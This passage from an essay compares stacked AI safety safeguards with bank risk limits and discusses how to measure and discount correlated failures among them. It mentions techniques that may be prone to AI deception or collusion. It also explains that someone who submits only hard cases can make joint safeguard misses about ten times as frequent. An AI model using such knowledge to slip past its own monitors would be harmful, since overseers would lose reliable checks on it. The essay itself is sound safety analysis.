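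These are judgements about techniques, some of which nobody has tried on a leading model. The judgements are inconsistent in at least one place. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail for different reasons, and they call their analysis highly exploratory.

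The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so counting shared weaknesses can't give a joint failure rate. Two techniques that share one likely weakness could fail together more often than two that share six very unlikely ones. If there were a 2% chance that good behaviour fails to carry over, and this would defeat all six vulnerable techniques, using all six together would still leave at least a 2% risk.

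### What developers could borrow from banks

A developer can measure joint failures by running every safeguard on the same cases, including those another safeguard has already caught, and recording each result. In normal operation, a case that one safeguard blocks may never reach the others, so the developer can't tell whether they would have caught it. The developer can then divide the observed joint miss rate by the product of the separate miss rates, a measure similar to one that Ghanem proposes. The result is 1 for independent safeguards and 5.4 in the example with hard cases.

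Developers have an advantage over banks because they can create thousands of test cases instead of waiting for bad days. In 1,000 harmful cases, two safeguards that each miss 10% would both miss about 10 if their failures are independent and about 55 if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Very low failure rates are much harder to verify. If two safeguards each miss one case in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same case about once in a million. To be 95% confident that the joint rate is no higher, a developer would need about three million suitable test cases without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software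 requires.

AI developers could apply the idea behind banks' stress-loss limits by testing all their safeguards together against a single event that could weaken several at once. The event might be an upgrade to the underlying model, an unfamiliar kind of task or a fault in software that several safeguards share. Testing each safeguard against its own worst event would miss these combined effects. But a developer has to think of the event in advance, just as a bank has to choose its scenarios.

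Developers could also give only limited credit for independence that they haven't demonstrated. The cases that every safeguard misses can't outnumber the cases that the best one misses, however closely their failures are related. If the best safeguard's miss rate is correct for the cases that matter, it is therefore a safe upper limit on the miss rate of all the safeguards together, much as the sum of the desks' expected shortfalls was an upper limit for a bank.

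Capital rules give half weight to the diversification that a bank's model shows between risk classes. A developer could apply the same rule to two safeguards that each miss 10% of cases. Both would miss the same case 1% of the time if their failures were independent and 10% of the time if they were completely dependent. Averaging the two gives 5.5%, which is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5. With ten such safeguards, the rule would still give 5%, so a developer would gain almost nothing from adding more without evidence that they fail on different cases. The weight of one half is as arbitrary here as it is in banking, and developers should replace it with measured joint failure rates where possible.

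### Where the comparison breaks down

A trading loss appears in a bank's accounts, usually by the next day, but a safeguard's failure may go unrecorded if nobody notices the harm or connects it to the AI system. A developer can easily mistake these unnoticed failures for success. Developers also replace their models often, and results for an old model may not apply to a new one.

The nuclear industry has a much better record of failures than AI developers do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of events in which two or more components failed or deteriorated because of a shared cause. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on 15 years of such data. Even with a comparable database, AI developers would have to decide how relevant earlier models' failures are to newer ones.

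Another difference is that people who want to misuse an AI system can choose which cases its safeguards face. In the example with hard cases, 5.4% of a normal mix got past both safeguards. If someone could recognise the hard cases and submitted only those, 53% would get past both. The correlation between the safeguards' misses would be zero, because all the cases would be equally hard, yet joint failures would be about ten times as frequent. A correlation that a developer measures on ordinary cases can therefore be very misleading about deliberate misuse. Banks have a milder version of this problem when traders look for positions that their risk limits don't capture.

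Failures also combine differently. A bank adds up its desks' results, so one desk's loss can breach the firm-wide limit by itself, and another desk's gain can prevent a breach. A stack of safeguards fails only if all of them miss the same case, which is most like every desk breaching its VaR on the same day. The frequency of simultaneous failures therefore matters even more for safeguards than for desks.

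A bank can also hold capital to absorb losses above its limit and earn the money back later, because trading gains offset losses. An AI developer can similarly remedy some harms, for instance by correcting a wrong answer or compensating a customer. But if a single failure of the safeguards could cause irreversible harm on a large scale, preventing other harms would not make up for it, however many were prevented.
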